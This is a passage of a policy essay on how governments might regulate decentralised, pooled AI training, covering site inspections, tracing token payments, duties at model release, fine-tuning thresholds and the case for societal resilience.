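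Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where a treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 visits a year to each other's bases. Rahman thinks that inspecting even one site could expose a whole network, but recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because a well-designed training run continues when it loses some of them. Pooled machines are harder to inspect than military bases, which are few and whose locations both governments knew. The machines may be in offices and spare bedrooms, and in the US an inspector would normally need a warrant to enter a home. Inspections therefore work best after a registry or an informer has narrowed the search.

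Investigators can also trace payments. Somebody who secretly buys hardware for a very large run spends millions or billions of dollars, and banks and chip sellers will have records of it. Each member of a pool spends too little to stand out, but the payments members receive may be easier to trace. Exchanges in the US and the EU must identify customers who swap tokens for ordinary money, so officials with legal grounds could learn who had earned tokens from a particular run. This check covers contributors whether they own or rent their machines, even in a network without an organiser. It doesn't cover people who take part unpaid, or who never cash in their tokens at a regulated exchange.

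### Duties on the finished model

A government could also regulate the model when it is released, rather than the training. This would cover every kind of pool that publishes its model, regardless of whose machines trained it. Some laws already impose duties of this kind. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on a new model when they deploy it. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not models that may pose a systemic risk.

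Someone has to be responsible for the release, which is harder to arrange when an anonymous account publishes the model than when Covenant AI does. Lawmakers could ask websites that host models for download to hold back very large ones until an identifiable person has tested them. They could ask the same of cloud companies that run a model for thousands of paying users. Neither measure would stop people from copying the weights among themselves.

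The main weakness of a duty to test is that it helps only if the developer tests the model before releasing the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A duty that applies only at release would also miss models that are never released. Pluralis, for example, hopes to keep its models inside the network and sell access to them, so the duty would have to cover selling access too.

The bystanders a rule could affect here are mostly people who adapt existing models, and a careless rule would treat each of them as a developer. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This protects a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model over a weekend. The threshold works less well for Bittensor's new contest, in which successive contestants improve the same model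 and each may use less than a third.

### What pools might be good for

Strict controls would also suppress whatever good decentralised training might do. Kryś and colleagues discuss three benefits that its supporters expect.

The first is wider access. Cheap models that many people own together could keep individuals and smaller countries from depending on a few foreign companies. This benefit is modest today because people can already download good open-weight models for free, but it would grow if companies stopped publishing their weights.

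Pools could also learn from data that its owners won't hand over, such as conversations, readings from cars or CCTV recordings. Each owner would train on its own data and share only the changes to the model. Several hospitals could build a model together this way without any patient record leaving its building. This is probably the strongest of the three arguments, but it doesn't require a pool of strangers. The hospitals would know each other, and a duty on their organiser would be only a small burden. With CCTV, the owner's consent also doesn't mean that the people recorded have consented.

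Supporters of decentralised training also hope it will weaken the power of the largest AI companies. Kryś and colleagues sympathise with this aim but expect those companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that works and will still have far more chips. A pool is more likely to preserve an independent alternative than to overtake them. That alternative could still matter to a university that can't afford a cluster, and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would remove one of its few ways to train larger models.

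### Accepting some spread

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall, but join other researchers in calling for more work on societal resilience, which means accepting that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and preparing for them. Helen Toner, the policy researcher they cite, argued in 2025 that governments should use the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it reaches models that anyone can run. During that time, software companies can fix the flaws such models find, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully.

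Such defences work no matter who trained the model or where, so they cover even a training run with no organiser. They also burden hobbyists and universities far less than a register of their machines would. But they take time and money, and they may not be ready before the ability spreads. They also can't be prepared for attacks that nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of attack on a hospital's systems.

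Scher and colleagues would accept part of this. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, and even wars that AI helped to cause. Their treaty is mainly aimed at AI that people can't control at all, and they see no adequate defence against that after the fact.

The two positions assume different things about the large companies, so they conflict less than they seem to. If those companies keep building bigger models, a pool will probably produce a new ability only after they do, which would give defenders some warning. If a treaty limited the companies' training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a pooled run using little more than twice the compute of Covenant-72B would pass the limit and could produce the most capable new model in the world. A halt to frontier training would therefore need strict control of small clusters. Without a halt, the same control would mostly prevent people from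 training models weaker than ones they can already download.
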